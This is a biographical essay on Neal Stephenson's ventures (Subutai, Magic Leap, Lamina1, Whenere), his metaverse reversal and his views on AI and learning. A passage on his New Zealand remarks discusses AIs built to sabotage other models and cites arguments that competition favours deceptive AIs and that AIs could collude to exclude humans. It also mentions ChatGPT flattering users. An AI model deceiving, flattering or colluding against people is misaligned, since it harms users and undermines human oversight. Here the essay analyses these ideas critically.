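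In June 2012 Subutai asked for $500,000 on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, and about 9,000 people pledged roughly $526,000. Subutai planned to build a prototype and use it to attract investors who would pay for the full game, but it failed to find any. By September 2013 the money had run out, and the team told backers that it would carry on in the evenings and at weekends. Stephenson cancelled the project a year later. Subutai had delivered the prototype it promised, but many backers had been hoping for a full game. Stephenson said that the prototype was technically innovative but not much fun to play, and that he had probably cared too much about historical accuracy and too little about making a game that investors would want.

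### Magic Leap

Stephenson joined Magic Leap, a Florida start-up, as Chief Futurist in 2014. The company was developing an augmented-reality headset with transparent lenses. Its cameras and sensors measured the room, and a small computer worn on the hip drew images that seemed to sit on a real table or behind a sofa. An image that lags or drifts is easier to notice in augmented reality than in virtual reality because the wearer can compare it with the real room.

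Stephenson learned there that a convincing three-dimensional world doesn't need stereoscopy, a slightly different picture for each eye, although science fiction had assumed it did (Ball 2024, *Interviewing Epic Games Founder/CEO Tim Sweeney and Author/Entrepreneur Neal Stephenson*). The brain uses many other cues to judge depth, which is why people with one eye still perceive it.

As Chief Futurist at Magic Leap, Stephenson ran a "content R & D squad" that developed new experiences for the company's headset, according to Lamina1's biography of him. His work was thus a way to find out what people would do with the headset. One of his colleagues was Karen Laur, an early employee of the game company Valve who had worked on *Half-Life*.

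Magic Leap had raised more than $2 billion by the time its first headset went on sale in August 2018, for $2,295. It reportedly sold about 6,000 in the first six months. In April 2020 the company laid off about half its staff and turned from consumers to business customers, and Stephenson left that year. He and several colleagues had built a fictional world there, which they reused in *New Found Land: The Long Haul*, an audio drama that Audible released in June 2021.

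Epic Games, which makes *Fortnite* and the Unreal game engine, then gave him a grant for a project based on *The Rise and Fall of D.O.D.O.* The project was to use virtual production, which means making film scenes inside a game engine.

### Lamina1

On 28 October 2021, Facebook renamed itself Meta and announced that it would build the metaverse. Stephenson was in his machine shop when John Gaeta, a former Magic Leap colleague, texted him "Sorry for your loss." He assumed Gaeta had the wrong number, then looked at the news. For weeks he had to tell strangers that Meta had neither consulted nor paid him, and that he wasn't going to sue. He told Ball that he expected another fad to replace this one within a year or so, and decided to "make use of the notoriety while it lasted" to create something sustainable.

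Stephenson founded Lamina1 in 2022 with Peter Vessenes, a co-founder of the Bitcoin Foundation, to provide infrastructure for a metaverse that no single company would own. He reasoned that people will only visit virtual worlds that are worth visiting, and that somebody has to pay the people who can build them. Most of those people work in games and film. In its 2022 white paper, Lamina1 complained that creators give up between 30 and 70 per cent of their revenue to lenders and middlemen, and that Meta proposed to take nearly half of their sales in its virtual world.

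The company responded by building its own layer-1 blockchain, adapted from the Avalanche blockchain. If an artist makes a virtual sword, she can register it on the chain, which records the sword's properties and her account as its creator. The computers that run the network check the entry, and afterwards nobody can secretly alter the record. Their operators have put up tokens as a deposit, which gives them a reason to be honest (this is called proof of stake). When a second artist builds an armoury that includes the sword, his entry refers to hers. The creators then set up a payment group that lists everybody who is owed a share. When a player buys the armoury, a smart contract, a program stored on the chain, sends each person their share of the money.

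Ethereum, the best-known blockchain for smart contracts, charges a fee called gas for every step of a calculation, so splitting a small payment among thousands of people can cost more than the payment is worth. Lamina1 planned a separate payment network that could cheaply pay groups of hundreds of thousands of people. It also wanted to let the publisher of a smart contract pay the gas, so that newcomers wouldn't have to buy cryptocurrency first.

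Much of this was still a plan. The white paper described the system for paying rights holders as "an area of active research" and ended with a disclaimer that nothing in it should be taken as a promise.

Some of the limits would have remained even with better software. The chain can prove that an account registered the sword on a certain day, but not that the account's owner made it, so a thief who registers it first gets the better record. It also can't stop anyone from copying the image and selling it elsewhere, and the smart contract controls only payments that pass through it.

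Stephenson acknowledged part of this problem. Non-fungible tokens, or NFTs, are blockchain entries that identify a single item and its owner, and artists had sold many of them believing that the attached contracts protected their rights. He told Ball that these smart contracts "weren't smart, and they weren't contracts", because nobody could enforce them. He pointed to Mattereum, a British company that was basing royalty agreements on UK law. That is probably the right remedy, but it relies on courts, and much of the appeal of blockchains lay in avoiding them.

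Stephenson said game developers found the idea of interoperability, or carrying an object from one game into another, insulting. He called it "technically ridiculous" for existing games, because an object made for one doesn't work in another, but thought designers could build new worlds to share objects from the start. Epic's chief executive, Tim Sweeney, who joined the conversation with Ball, wanted much the same thing but described it as a matter of common standards and revenue-sharing deals between companies. Sweeney admired blockchain technology and thought that speculation and scams had badly damaged it.

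Stephenson contributed both creative work and his name to Lamina1. In its white paper, Lamina1 promised a virtual world called "Neal Stephenson's THEEE METAVERSE" to bring people to its blockchain, and quoted Magic Leap's founder, Rony Abovitz, on the "moral and philosophical power" Stephenson could bring to the story. Rebecca Barkin, who had spent five years at Magic Leap, ran the business. The Block (2023) reported that she became chief executive after a few months as acting president.

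The roadmap scheduled a test network for November 2022 and the finished chain for mid-2023, but Lamina1 spent 2023 on test networks. In August 2024 it claimed to have brought in 65,000 active users over two years, according to GeekWire. That is a respectable number for a new blockchain, though tiny for a virtual world, and it doesn't measure how many users made or bought anything.

The same announcement introduced Artefact, a collaboration with Wētā Workshop, the New Zealand company that made props and effects for the *Lord of the Rings* films. Participants would investigate mysterious objects connected with Stephenson's fiction, and the most enthusiastic could add to the invented world. Lamina1 planned to start the project that autumn.

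Artefact arrived on a different chain over a year after the announcement. The Cryptonomist's *Neal Stephenson brings Lamina1 to Linea* (2025) reported in September that Lamina1 was moving to Linea, a layer-2 network built by the Ethereum company Consensys. Linea processes transactions in batches outside Ethereum, then posts a short cryptographic proof to Ethereum that it handled them correctly. Avetisyan names Joe Lubin, the head of Consensys, and the firm Systemic Ventures as backers of the deal in *Lamina1 seals Linea pact to launch “Spaces” for creator-owned media on Ethereum*.

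Artefact was to be the first project in Spaces, Lamina1's new platform for interactive stories that lets creators keep control of their work. BlockchainGamer.biz's *Lamina1 links with Linea to launch Neal Stephenson’s Artefact interactive project* describes it as a role-playing experience in a "post-AI world", where players join rival factions, collect fragments of data and influence the plot. Stephenson introduced it to his newsletter readers that October with a "quasi-serious proposal" from an earlier talk on AI.

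The move undercut the original case for the company. In 2022 Lamina1 had argued that no existing chain met the needs of the metaverse and that chains designed for finance "miss the mark". Three years later it settled on a general-purpose network run by someone else. This was probably sensible, since a small company saves a great deal by not maintaining a blockchain, and creators may not care which one records their work. But it suggests that the lack of a specially designed chain was never what held the metaverse back. The Cryptonomist cites 230 million transactions on Linea by the end of 2024, which shows that the network was busy but doesn't measure demand for Artefact.

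Lamina1's condition and Stephenson's role there are hard to establish as of late 2026. In January 2025 the company's biography still called him co-founder and chairman, and he was promoting Artefact nine months later. None of the posts he published between November 2025 and July 2026 has Lamina1 or Artefact in its title, and he mentions neither in his March 2026 essay on the metaverse. He may still be chairman, but he doesn't seem to have been putting much of his public effort into the company.

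### Whenere

While Lamina1 was building its chain, Stephenson started Whenere (from "when" and "where") to make a place he would want to visit. It began with Virj, a character from additional *Snow Crash* material he had been writing. He and Laur built Virj with Inworld AI, a company that connects large language models to game characters, and showed the character at the Game Developers Conference in March 2023. Laur had been thinking about something like Whenere for years, and Stephenson calls her its originator. They founded the company with Jamil Moledina in August 2023, and Tadhg Kelly joined later.

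To talk to a character like Virj, the player speaks. Software turns the speech into text and sends it to a language model that has instructions about what the character knows and how they behave. The model writes a reply, and software from another company, ElevenLabs, turns it into a voice. The game engine receives the sound along with instructions for moving the face. Stephenson was astonished by how well this worked. He told Ball that most games are about shooting because a mouse is very good at pointing and clicking. Conversation could support other kinds of game.

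Virj could hold a conversation but could not keep track of where he was standing. Game engines track space well, so Whenere combined one with the language model. Stephenson did not want to use the model for plot, because inventing stories is the part that fans enjoy.

Whenere's first world was based on Jane Austen's *Pride and Prejudice*. Characters would perform the book with its original dialogue, and users could change their faces, clothes and voices, rearrange the furniture, or write a new script and save the result as a video. They could also enter the world in a suitable role and talk to people. A researcher assembled each character's knowledge from public-domain sources and recorded where it came from.

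Asked why he hadn't started with one of his own books, Stephenson said that older contracts tied up the rights to the famous ones and that his sales were "microscopic" beside those of the biggest hits. *Snow Crash* had sold about a million copies in thirty years, while the *Twilight* novels sold tens of millions in a single year. Austen's work was popular and free to use, and her novel is mostly people standing and talking, which costs far less to animate than a battle.

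By mid-2024 Whenere had a working prototype. Stephenson, a few other investors and a grant from Epic had paid for it, and the company was raising more money on the crowdfunding site Wefunder. Whenere does not appear to have released a finished product since, and Stephenson's later writing about virtual worlds doesn't mention it.

### "My Prodigal Brainchild"

According to Quartz, Meta announced in March 2026 that Horizon Worlds, the virtual world at the centre of its plans, would leave its Quest headsets by 15 June but continue on phones. The Shortcut's *Meta is shutting down Horizon Worlds VR* (2026) carried an update on 20 March that Meta had changed its mind. However, RTÉ reported that Meta would keep only some existing apps available in the headset version and add no new ones.

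Stephenson published "My Prodigal Brainchild" three days after the reversal and treated the project as dead. He wrote that Meta had reportedly spent $80 billion on it. Okoth (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg’s $80 Billion Metaverse Dream Just Died*, gives nearly the same figure for operating losses since 2020 at Reality Labs, the Meta division that also makes headsets and smart glasses. RTÉ's figure is $88 billion over seven years. Horizon Worlds accounts for only part of either total.

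At Magic Leap, Stephenson used to ask people whether they really thought everybody would still be staring at little rectangles in their hands in twenty years. He thought the answer was obviously no. In the essay, he writes, "Reader, I have changed my mind." People don't like wearing things on their faces, and he thinks he might have guessed this from the money and effort they spend on making their faces look good.

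He also thinks goggles were meant to solve a problem that has since gone away. When he was writing *Snow Crash* in 1990, screens were heavy, blurry and flickering, so it was reasonable to expect that convincing 3D would need a headset. *Doom* came out the year after the novel and made players feel they were running through a solid place on an ordinary monitor. Graphics cards kept improving, while for years headsets had a delay between head movement and picture that made people sick. He now sees "no business case" for them. In 2024 he told Ball that he hadn't tried Apple's Vision Pro and wouldn't buy one, because his drawer of expensive, unused goggles was full.

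A reader replied under the essay that Meta's money may not have been wasted. Headset research funded work on computer vision, sensors, optics and room mapping, which augmented-reality glasses also need. People might well prefer seeing a digital object on their own kitchen table to sitting in a virtual room. Okoth reports that Meta was moving money into smart glasses as well as AI.

Stephenson had argued in the essay that shrinking the device until it looks like ordinary glasses makes it creepy, because other people can't tell whether the wearer is looking at them or filming them, whereas someone holding up a phone is obvious. People found Google Glass creepy, which led to the word "glasshole", and he thinks they are reacting the same way to Meta's glasses.

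Stephenson describes the social problem well but gives little reason to think it will last. People got used to strangers talking on hands-free phones in the street, and they may get used to this. He was also just as sure of the opposite view ten years ago. His argument about the metaverse is safer, because glasses that label a street or take photographs could sell very well without anybody entering a shared virtual world.

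Stephenson draws on what he saw at Magic Leap to explain why developers avoid headsets. He writes that a headset typically has a few thousand units in circulation, while other platforms have hundreds of millions of users, so no developer will make anything for it unless somebody pays them to. He credits Magic Leap with paying senior developers decent salaries for years, but even that wasn't enough. A few thousand is accurate for Magic Leap but far too low for Meta, which had sold roughly 20 million Quest headsets by early 2023. Meta's experience still supports his broader point, since Horizon Worlds didn't attract a large audience despite the millions of headsets sold.

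Developers also risk losing years of work, because headset software often can't start once the manufacturer shuts down its servers. Magic Leap ended the cloud services for its first headset at the end of 2024. Stephenson says technology companies misjudge this because they don't realise that game developers behave like artists, who care whether their work survives.

Meanwhile, he argues, hundreds of millions of people already use the metaverse. He gives about 380 million monthly users for *Roblox*, 60 million for *Minecraft* and 650 million for *Fortnite*, though the *Fortnite* figure counts registered accounts and so isn't comparable with the other two. In all three, people move around a three-dimensional space as avatars and meet others over the internet. He says the only difference from the metaverse of the tombstone cartoons is the lack of goggles.

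*Roblox* and *Fortnite* also differ from the metaverse as Stephenson had earlier defined it. In 2024 he told Ball that it is a universe whose space all users perceive in the same way, and that no single entity controls it. *Roblox* and *Fortnite* each belong to one company. Sweeney explained in the same conversation that *Fortnite*'s main game runs as a huge number of separate copies, each with 100 players who can't see anybody in the others. The games show that people enjoy virtual worlds on flat screens, but not that anyone has built the open, continuous world that Lamina1 was supposed to serve.

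Stephenson's last piece of advice is about plot. Readers meet the Metaverse in a novel, where things happen for a reason and the story ends. Engineers who build it without the story may end up with "a lot of randos milling around waiting for something to happen". *Fortnite* avoids this with a simple, repetitive structure. Players know roughly what will happen in a session, though not the details, and that it will end in about twenty minutes.

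He thinks designers can do much more with structure, and that one millionth of what Meta spent, or $80,000, could pay for real progress by a small, talented team. Clang had more than six times that amount, and the money ran out before the game was fun to play, though a team today can start with Epic's tools and an existing audience. That spring, while he waited for *D: Heavy Water* to come out, he was working with such a team and writing code in Verse, a language Epic is developing for worlds of this kind.

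## The Primer, the Graphomane newsletter and his views on AI

Nearly thirty years before Whenere, Stephenson imagined a book that talks to a child and teaches her. Wong (2024), in *Neal Stephenson’s AI Predictions*, asked Stephenson whether he had set out to write about an intelligent machine. He said the idea came from a mobile over his baby's crib. It had cards with simple shapes, which parents were supposed to replace as the baby's eyesight developed. Stephenson wondered what would happen if somebody extended that to every kind of learning. He assumed an AI was involved somewhere in generating the story, but he didn't go into it much.

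### The Primer and its three readers

*The Diamond Age* (1995) takes place in a future where machines can assemble almost anything from molecules and people belong to tribes instead of nations. Lord Finkle-McGraw, a leading neo-Victorian, made his own fortune. He gave his children good schools and useful connections, but they grew up without the qualities that had made him successful. He suspects this is because they never had to struggle. He can't openly interfere in his granddaughter Elizabeth's upbringing, but nobody can object to an educational book, so he commissions an engineer, John Hackworth, to build the Young Lady's Illustrated Primer. He wants it to steer her towards an interesting life, which he thinks requires a subversive attitude.

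Hackworth secretly makes a copy of the Primer for his own daughter, Fiona. A street gang steals it from him, and one of the boys, Harv, gives it to his four-year-old sister Nell, who lives in a slum with a neglectful mother and her violent boyfriends. (Fiona gets a copy later.) The Primer responds to events around its reader and works them into a continuing story. Nell's four toys become the companions of a Princess Nell, whose adventures follow the patterns of old folk tales. When Nell is in danger at home, the story teaches her to defend herself, and as she gets older the adventures turn into problems in logic and computing.

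An actor in interactive entertainment, or "ractor", is paid to read the Primer's lines over the network. Miranda Redpath takes so many of Nell's sessions that she becomes something like a mother to a child she has never met. Stephenson told Wong that ractors are scarce, which makes the Primer a luxury. A man in the novel who wants to manufacture it on a huge scale uses automatically generated voices because there aren't enough actors in the world.

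In *Emerson, AI, and The Force*, a talk to AI researchers in San Francisco on 18 June 2025, Stephenson said that Elizabeth and Fiona eventually lose interest in the Primer and put it aside, while Nell comes out with close to superhuman abilities. That summary is a bit unfair to Elizabeth, who runs away from her family to join a secretive underground group. Her grandfather is pleased, because he wanted the book to make her subversive. Different people also voiced the girls' copies. Fiona's father kept in touch with her through hers, and Miranda voiced Nell's, so the novel doesn't credit the software alone for how Nell turned out.

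*A tip from Neal Stephenson* (Willison, 2024) describes a Reddit exchange from about 2012 in which a user whose "ultimate goal in life" was to make the Primer real asked Stephenson what to be sure to get right. He replied, "Kids need to get answers from humans who love them."

The Primer has inspired many technologists. Amazon's engineers code-named the first Kindle "Fiona" after Hackworth's daughter. Andy Matuschak, who designs tools for learning, wrote in *Exorcising us of the Primer* (2024) that most technologists interested in education would say they dream of building the Primer, a passage quoted in MetaFilter's *Kids need to get answers from humans who love them* (2024). Matuschak used to share that dream but now thinks it is a bad one, partly because the Primer has its own agenda and treats the girl's interests as side trips. The historian Niall Ferguson, quoted in the Libertarian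 Futurist Society's *The Diamond Age*, says that such a primer "now exists in multiple, competing forms" for anyone with an internet connection.

Stephenson is less sure. When Cowen (2024) put the same idea to him in *Neal Stephenson on History, Spycraft, and American-Soviet Parallels*, he agreed that language models can now supply one necessary part, since they will explain almost anything. But he thought the special relationship between the child and the book was missing, and that somebody would have to package the technology as an object that a child could pick up and open at the page she needed that day.

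He had told Wong eight months earlier that a good AI tutor would learn how a particular child learns, then pick the best explanation of Pythagoras' theorem from the thousands already online. He saw this as a different kind of AI from a large language model, which he called "a statistics engine that creates sentences that sound accurate". The distinction looks weaker now, because a language model can write an explanation tailored to the child instead of searching for one. This only helps if the explanation is right, however, and he worried about fabricated answers.

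Looking back on the novel in the 2025 talk, Stephenson was happy that the Primer doesn't always produce great results, which seemed realistic to him. But he also saw in the book a techno-utopian assumption he had shared with many people in the mid-1990s, that giving everyone access to all the world's knowledge would unlock vast human potential. He said that some of this had happened, but that many people would rather watch TikTok for eight hours a day, and that many who do their own "research" online come to believe that vaccines contain microchips.

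### Graphomane

Stephenson used to be famous for not answering his readers. In a passage that Jerz reproduces from an old essay, *Why I Am a Bad Correspondent*, he wrote that wanting to contact an author is natural and that he had felt it himself, but that it "turns out to be a bad idea". His normal contact with the public was to drop a finished manuscript into a FedEx box every couple of years. So the comics writer Warren Ellis wrote in *morning computer sociomediapath* that he was "faintly disturbed" to find that Stephenson had a Substack newsletter. The newsletter had started in 2024, a few months before *Polostan* came out.

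The newsletter's name, Graphomane, means a compulsive writer. Stephenson says it is mostly about "the intersection of tech and art", with digressions. Besides the whip physics and the complaint about a16z, he has written a series on the word "wrong" that covers the *Oxford English Dictionary* and the life of Thomas More, a selection of Edward Gibbon's best sentences, and a post about the American national anthem. In February 2026 he warned readers that someone was impersonating him by email and sending out "AI slop".

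He also discloses that he has a financial interest in some of the projects he writes about. This matters for his posts on AI and art because Whenere's characters ran on a language model, so he isn't an outsider who dislikes the technology on principle.

### Ideas and small decisions

In September 2024 Stephenson published an essay in Graphomane called *Idea Having Is Not Art*. He wrote that novelists are always meeting people who have "an idea for a book" and propose that the novelist write it and split the proceeds. In his view, these people don't understand that the work is in the writing. Somebody could have suggested to Leonardo da Vinci a picture of a woman sitting in a chair and smiling enigmatically, but the idea would have been worthless beside the painting, which consists of countless brushstrokes, each a small decision. Stephenson sees a person who types a prompt into an image generator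 as being in the same position as the person with an idea for a book, because the machine fills in everything between the idea and the finished picture and nobody decides any of it.

Stephenson had already made the argument to Wong that February, when he also complained that image generators benefit financially from the uncredited work of thousands of artists. He also thought that people had posted enormous quantities of the results without much selection. In October he told Cowen that people like art because it puts them in contact with the person who made all those decisions, who might be a sculptor dead for 2,500 years. In his view, that contact is lost if they know an algorithm made the work, and the work's value falls to zero because anyone can generate a million more.

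This explains well what is wrong with making one picture from one prompt. It works less well for somebody who generates two hundred versions, throws out most of them, combines a few and repaints the rest, because that person also makes many small decisions. Donald Judd had factories make parts of his sculptures, and few people would say he wasn't an artist. Photographers don't place every leaf on the tree either. Stephenson's argument therefore supports a difference of degree, which is probably right, though the title of his essay suggests a clean line.

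Cowen asked what happens if readers don't know that an AI wrote the book. Stephenson answered that this would involve constructing a lie, perhaps with a fake author and a fake fan club, and that he wasn't interested because he had too many unread books by humans on his shelf. That is a reasonable preference, but he concedes that the difference may not show in the text. His unread books also weaken his economic argument, since there are already far more human novels than anybody can read, and people still want particular ones.

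His own working method fits the theory. For about 25 years he has drafted his fiction with a fountain pen. He told Cowen that he types so fast that sentences reach the screen almost as soon as he thinks of them, which isn't necessarily good. Writing by hand gives him time to make the decisions, because he can easily improve or drop a sentence before he has written it down, whereas one on the screen takes on "a kind of permanence". Editing is also quicker, because he can cross out a paragraph with a big X.

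Stephenson described how he writes by hand in *Writing by Hand is Good for your Brain* (July 2026). The manuscript of the Baroque Cycle made a stack 42 inches high. The only book he hasn't written by hand since he switched is *The Rise and Fall of D.O.D.O.*, which he and Nicole Galland wrote by emailing Word files to each other. He says he has had no writer's cramp since switching, though he remembers getting a sore hand from school assignments as a child. He advises against pencils and cheap ballpoints because the writer has to press hard. He recommends cursive, notebooks that aren't too precious, and not worrying about ink. He finds a stylus on a tablet more tiring than a pen on paper because the hand relies on a little friction.

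Stephenson also discussed the work he chooses not to outsource and the broader question of who gets to control a technology as it develops in a public conversation with Rose on 13 October 2026, the day *D: Heavy Water* came out.

### "Remarks on AI from NZ"

Stephenson's best-known statement on AI is a ten-minute talk he gave to open a panel at a private event in New Zealand. He published it as *Remarks on AI from NZ* on 15 May 2025. The organisers wanted something to get people talking. He said he was "not really qualified" to make authoritative pronouncements on AI, and later added that he would need to know more about how AIs work to act on one of his own suggestions.

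He began with nuclear physics, which he had been reading about for Bomb Light. Hiroshima came as a complete surprise to most people, although physicists had been working on the nucleus for decades. The hydrogen bomb tests in the Pacific then made the science look useful only for explosions, when it had already produced X-rays, cancer treatments and watch dials that glowed in the dark. An artist who fears losing his career to an "AI mushroom cloud" may likewise not know about the less obvious and more useful kinds of AI. But the everyday applications of nuclear physics weren't all harmless. Many of the women who painted watch dials with radium died because they pointed their brushes with their lips.

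Then he turned to animals. Humans have always lived among other intelligences, he said, and it may be better to think of these as different from ours than as lesser versions of it. A sheepdog herds sheep better than any person, and a bat finds its way in the dark by ear. He placed animals on three axes:

| Axis | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| How much humans matter to the animal | Dragonflies, which probably don't know we exist | Lapdogs, which wouldn't survive ten minutes in the wild |
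| How well it understands human minds | Wolves, to which we are food that might fight back | Trained dogs, which can be painfully alert to our moods |
| How much harm it can do to humans | No example given | Big predators, but also horses, which can crush a person by accident, and swarms |

Stephenson compared chatbots to lapdogs, which are extremely attentive to humans and exist to make their lives easier. ChatGPT had recently been flattering users to a nauseating degree. He found chatbots the least interesting kind of AI and expected more from AIs like sheepdogs, which do useful things that people can't. He thought there would also be AIs like dragonflies, and others like ravens, which are aware of us but don't care about us. He thought some AIs might hurt us accidentally, as horses do, deliberately, as bears do, or in a frenzy without knowing we exist, as hornets do.

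The scheme is useful mainly because it separates things that people confuse. An AI can understand humans very well without caring about them, or be dangerous without being hostile. The comparison with animals is less useful for judging how likely each case is, because animals evolved slowly and people had thousands of years to get used to them. AI agents, the nearest thing to his sheepdogs, have advanced very quickly since he spoke. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) found that the best agents could do 2.5 per cent of a set of paid freelance projects as well as a professional, and by November 2026 Anthropic was reporting 41.3 per cent for its model Claude Fable 5.2.

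TidBITS's *From Animals to AI* (2025) recommended the remarks to Apple users within a week. Its writer credited a keynote Stephenson gave in 2000 with shaping much of his own thinking about digital privacy, so people may take Stephenson's advice even when he disclaims expertise.

### Would competition among AIs protect anyone?

Stephenson took some hope even about the dangerous AIs from nature, where competition stops any one species from becoming completely dominant. *Tyrannosaurus rex* had to worry about *Triceratops*, as well as parasites and food shortages. Training AIs to fight other AIs might preserve a healthy balance. Given the time and knowledge, he would build AIs whose sole purpose was to prey on existing models by feeding them false data, interrupting their power supplies and discouraging their investors. He preferred that to raising a possible "superpredator" in a sealed dish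 that supplied its every need. He accepted that probably nobody in the room could build such AIs.

The argument has an obvious gap, because humans did become dominant, largely by being cleverer than other species. The moa, a giant flightless bird in New Zealand, had coped with its natural predators for a very long time, but people hunted it to extinction within about two centuries of arriving. Competition keeps a balance among animals of roughly comparable power, and the worry is that AI will be far more powerful than humans.

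Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, had drawn nearly the opposite conclusion from the same biology in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He expects competition between companies and between armies to favour the AIs that are best at gaining influence, including by deception, because whoever holds back loses. Nothing in that competition selects for treating people well. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the danger of superhuman AI, had argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that playing AIs off against each other stops working once they can reason about each other's code and reach an agreement that excludes humans. Hendrycks's objection seems to be the bigger problem for Stephenson and applies sooner, while Yudkowsky's applies only to AIs much more capable than people.

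The idea also has a practical problem. An AI that is good at cutting the power to a data centre would also be good at cutting the power to a hospital, so the predators would need watching. In a comment under the post, a reader suggested a milder version, in which governments pay for AI tools that constantly test their own systems for weaknesses, somewhat like guard dogs. This version keeps the part of the idea that is probably right, that one AI can help defend against another, and leaves humans to decide what gets attacked.

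### Amputations and mites

Stephenson said he worried mainly that people who rely on AI would lose abilities of their own. The media theorist Marshall McLuhan is supposed to have said that "every augmentation is also an amputation", and Stephenson thought that billions of people now had access to larger augmentations, and larger amputations, than McLuhan could have imagined. He said teachers were all reporting that students "use ChatGPT for everything, and in consequence learn nothing". He feared at least one generation would become like the Eloi in H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine*, feeble people who depend on machinery they couldn't rebuild. He said humans who want a place in the competition have to stay fit for it.

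His remedy was to have students sit exams in supervised classrooms and write the answers by hand on blank paper. He said schools could start tomorrow, and that the only obstacles were institutional inertia and parents who don't want to see their children seriously challenged. A month later, in San Francisco, he called the idea impractical because many students had never really learned to write by hand and teachers were already overworked. By July 2026 he was reporting that schools had gone back to handwritten exams anyway, and that teachers were having trouble reading them.

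In the discussion afterwards, Stephenson made the remark that got the most attention, comparing humans' possible future with AI to the life of the tiny mites at the base of human eyelashes. The mites eat the dead skin that turns up there and do little or no harm, and they and most of their hosts are unaware of each other. If AI becomes as powerful as its most fervent believers expect, Stephenson said, humans might similarly thrive on the scraps that vastly more intelligent machines discard. He presented this as a fairly happy outcome. It fits awkwardly with his call for humans to be fit competitors, because the mites gave up competing long ago and are safe only as long as nobody minds them.

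### Useful failure

In the San Francisco talk, Stephenson raised the same worry about students. In his early twenties he had copied several passages from Ralph Waldo Emerson's essay *Self-Reliance* into a notebook. He had since reread it, hoping to find something about relying on one's own knowledge, but found Emerson telling people to trust whatever came into their heads. Stephenson thought this was sound advice for Emerson, who had been through Boston Latin School and Harvard, but "rubbish" for people who know less and haven't learned to think systematically. He compared it to the scene in *Star Wars* where Luke Skywalker switches off his targeting computer and trusts the Force. Stephenson had followed the advice himself, which led to a novel so bad that he never published it.

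Stephenson now thought that Finkle-McGraw's children lacked their father's stance, the conviction that one has a fighting chance against whatever gets in the way. People acquire it by trying difficult things and sometimes failing, with good mentors and with friends in the same position. AI takes that away by solving the problem for them. Students need some failure, but failure in an AI tool is considered a malfunction. Users get an answer without knowing how the machine produced it, and the companies have every reason to keep it that way, since they raise money by showing that their products solve problems.

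He didn't think AI had to work this way. He recommended Ferguson's plan for students to spend part of the day in a "Cloister" with books, teachers and no electronics, and the rest in a "Starship" with every tool available. One reader replied that schools had not been producing self-reliant thinkers before ChatGPT either. Another, who works with gifted young people, said that those who teach themselves can now reach the frontier of a field much faster.

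### Do students learn nothing?

Stephenson based "learn nothing" on what teachers were saying, much of it on Reddit. In the June talk he added what he called "hard data", from *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025) by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT. They recruited 54 people from universities around Boston and split them into three groups of 18. Over three sessions, one group wrote short essays with ChatGPT, one with a search engine and one with no tools, while electrode caps recorded their brain activity. The people without tools showed the strongest connections between brain regions and the ChatGPT group the weakest. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users couldn't correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just handed in, compared with two in each of the other groups.

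The failure to remember is striking, but the study is small and gives his claim only limited support. Lower brain activity may just mean that someone is doing less work, which is the reason for using the tool. Kosmyna and her colleagues didn't test whether anyone had learned a subject. The evidence on lasting effects is even weaker, because only 18 people came back for a fourth session, in which they swapped conditions.

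*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, came much closer to testing what worried Stephenson. Nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school practised mathematics with their notes and textbooks alone, with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, or with a version that had teachers' instructions to give hints rather than answers. They then took an exam without help. Compared with the textbook group, students with the ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better in practice but 17 per cent worse in the exam. Those with the hint-giving version did 127 per cent better in practice and about the same in the exam.

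A controlled trial at Harvard had a better result for AI. Gregory Kestin and colleagues reported in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025) that 194 physics students each learned one topic in a well-run class and another at home from an AI tutor. They typically learned more than twice as much from the tutor, in less time. But the tutor had the teachers' worked solutions, took students through one step at a time, and was instructed not to give away the whole answer. The trial covered only two lessons with able and motivated students, and it tested their learning only immediately afterwards.

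Stephenson's claim that students who use AI "learn nothing" is wrong as a general statement, and even the Turkish students with the plain chatbot learned something. His explanation has more support, because the students who could get answers on request did worse on their own, and the harm largely disappeared when the software made them do the work. Neither trial measured the confidence and resilience that he thinks students get from failing, and testing for those would take years.
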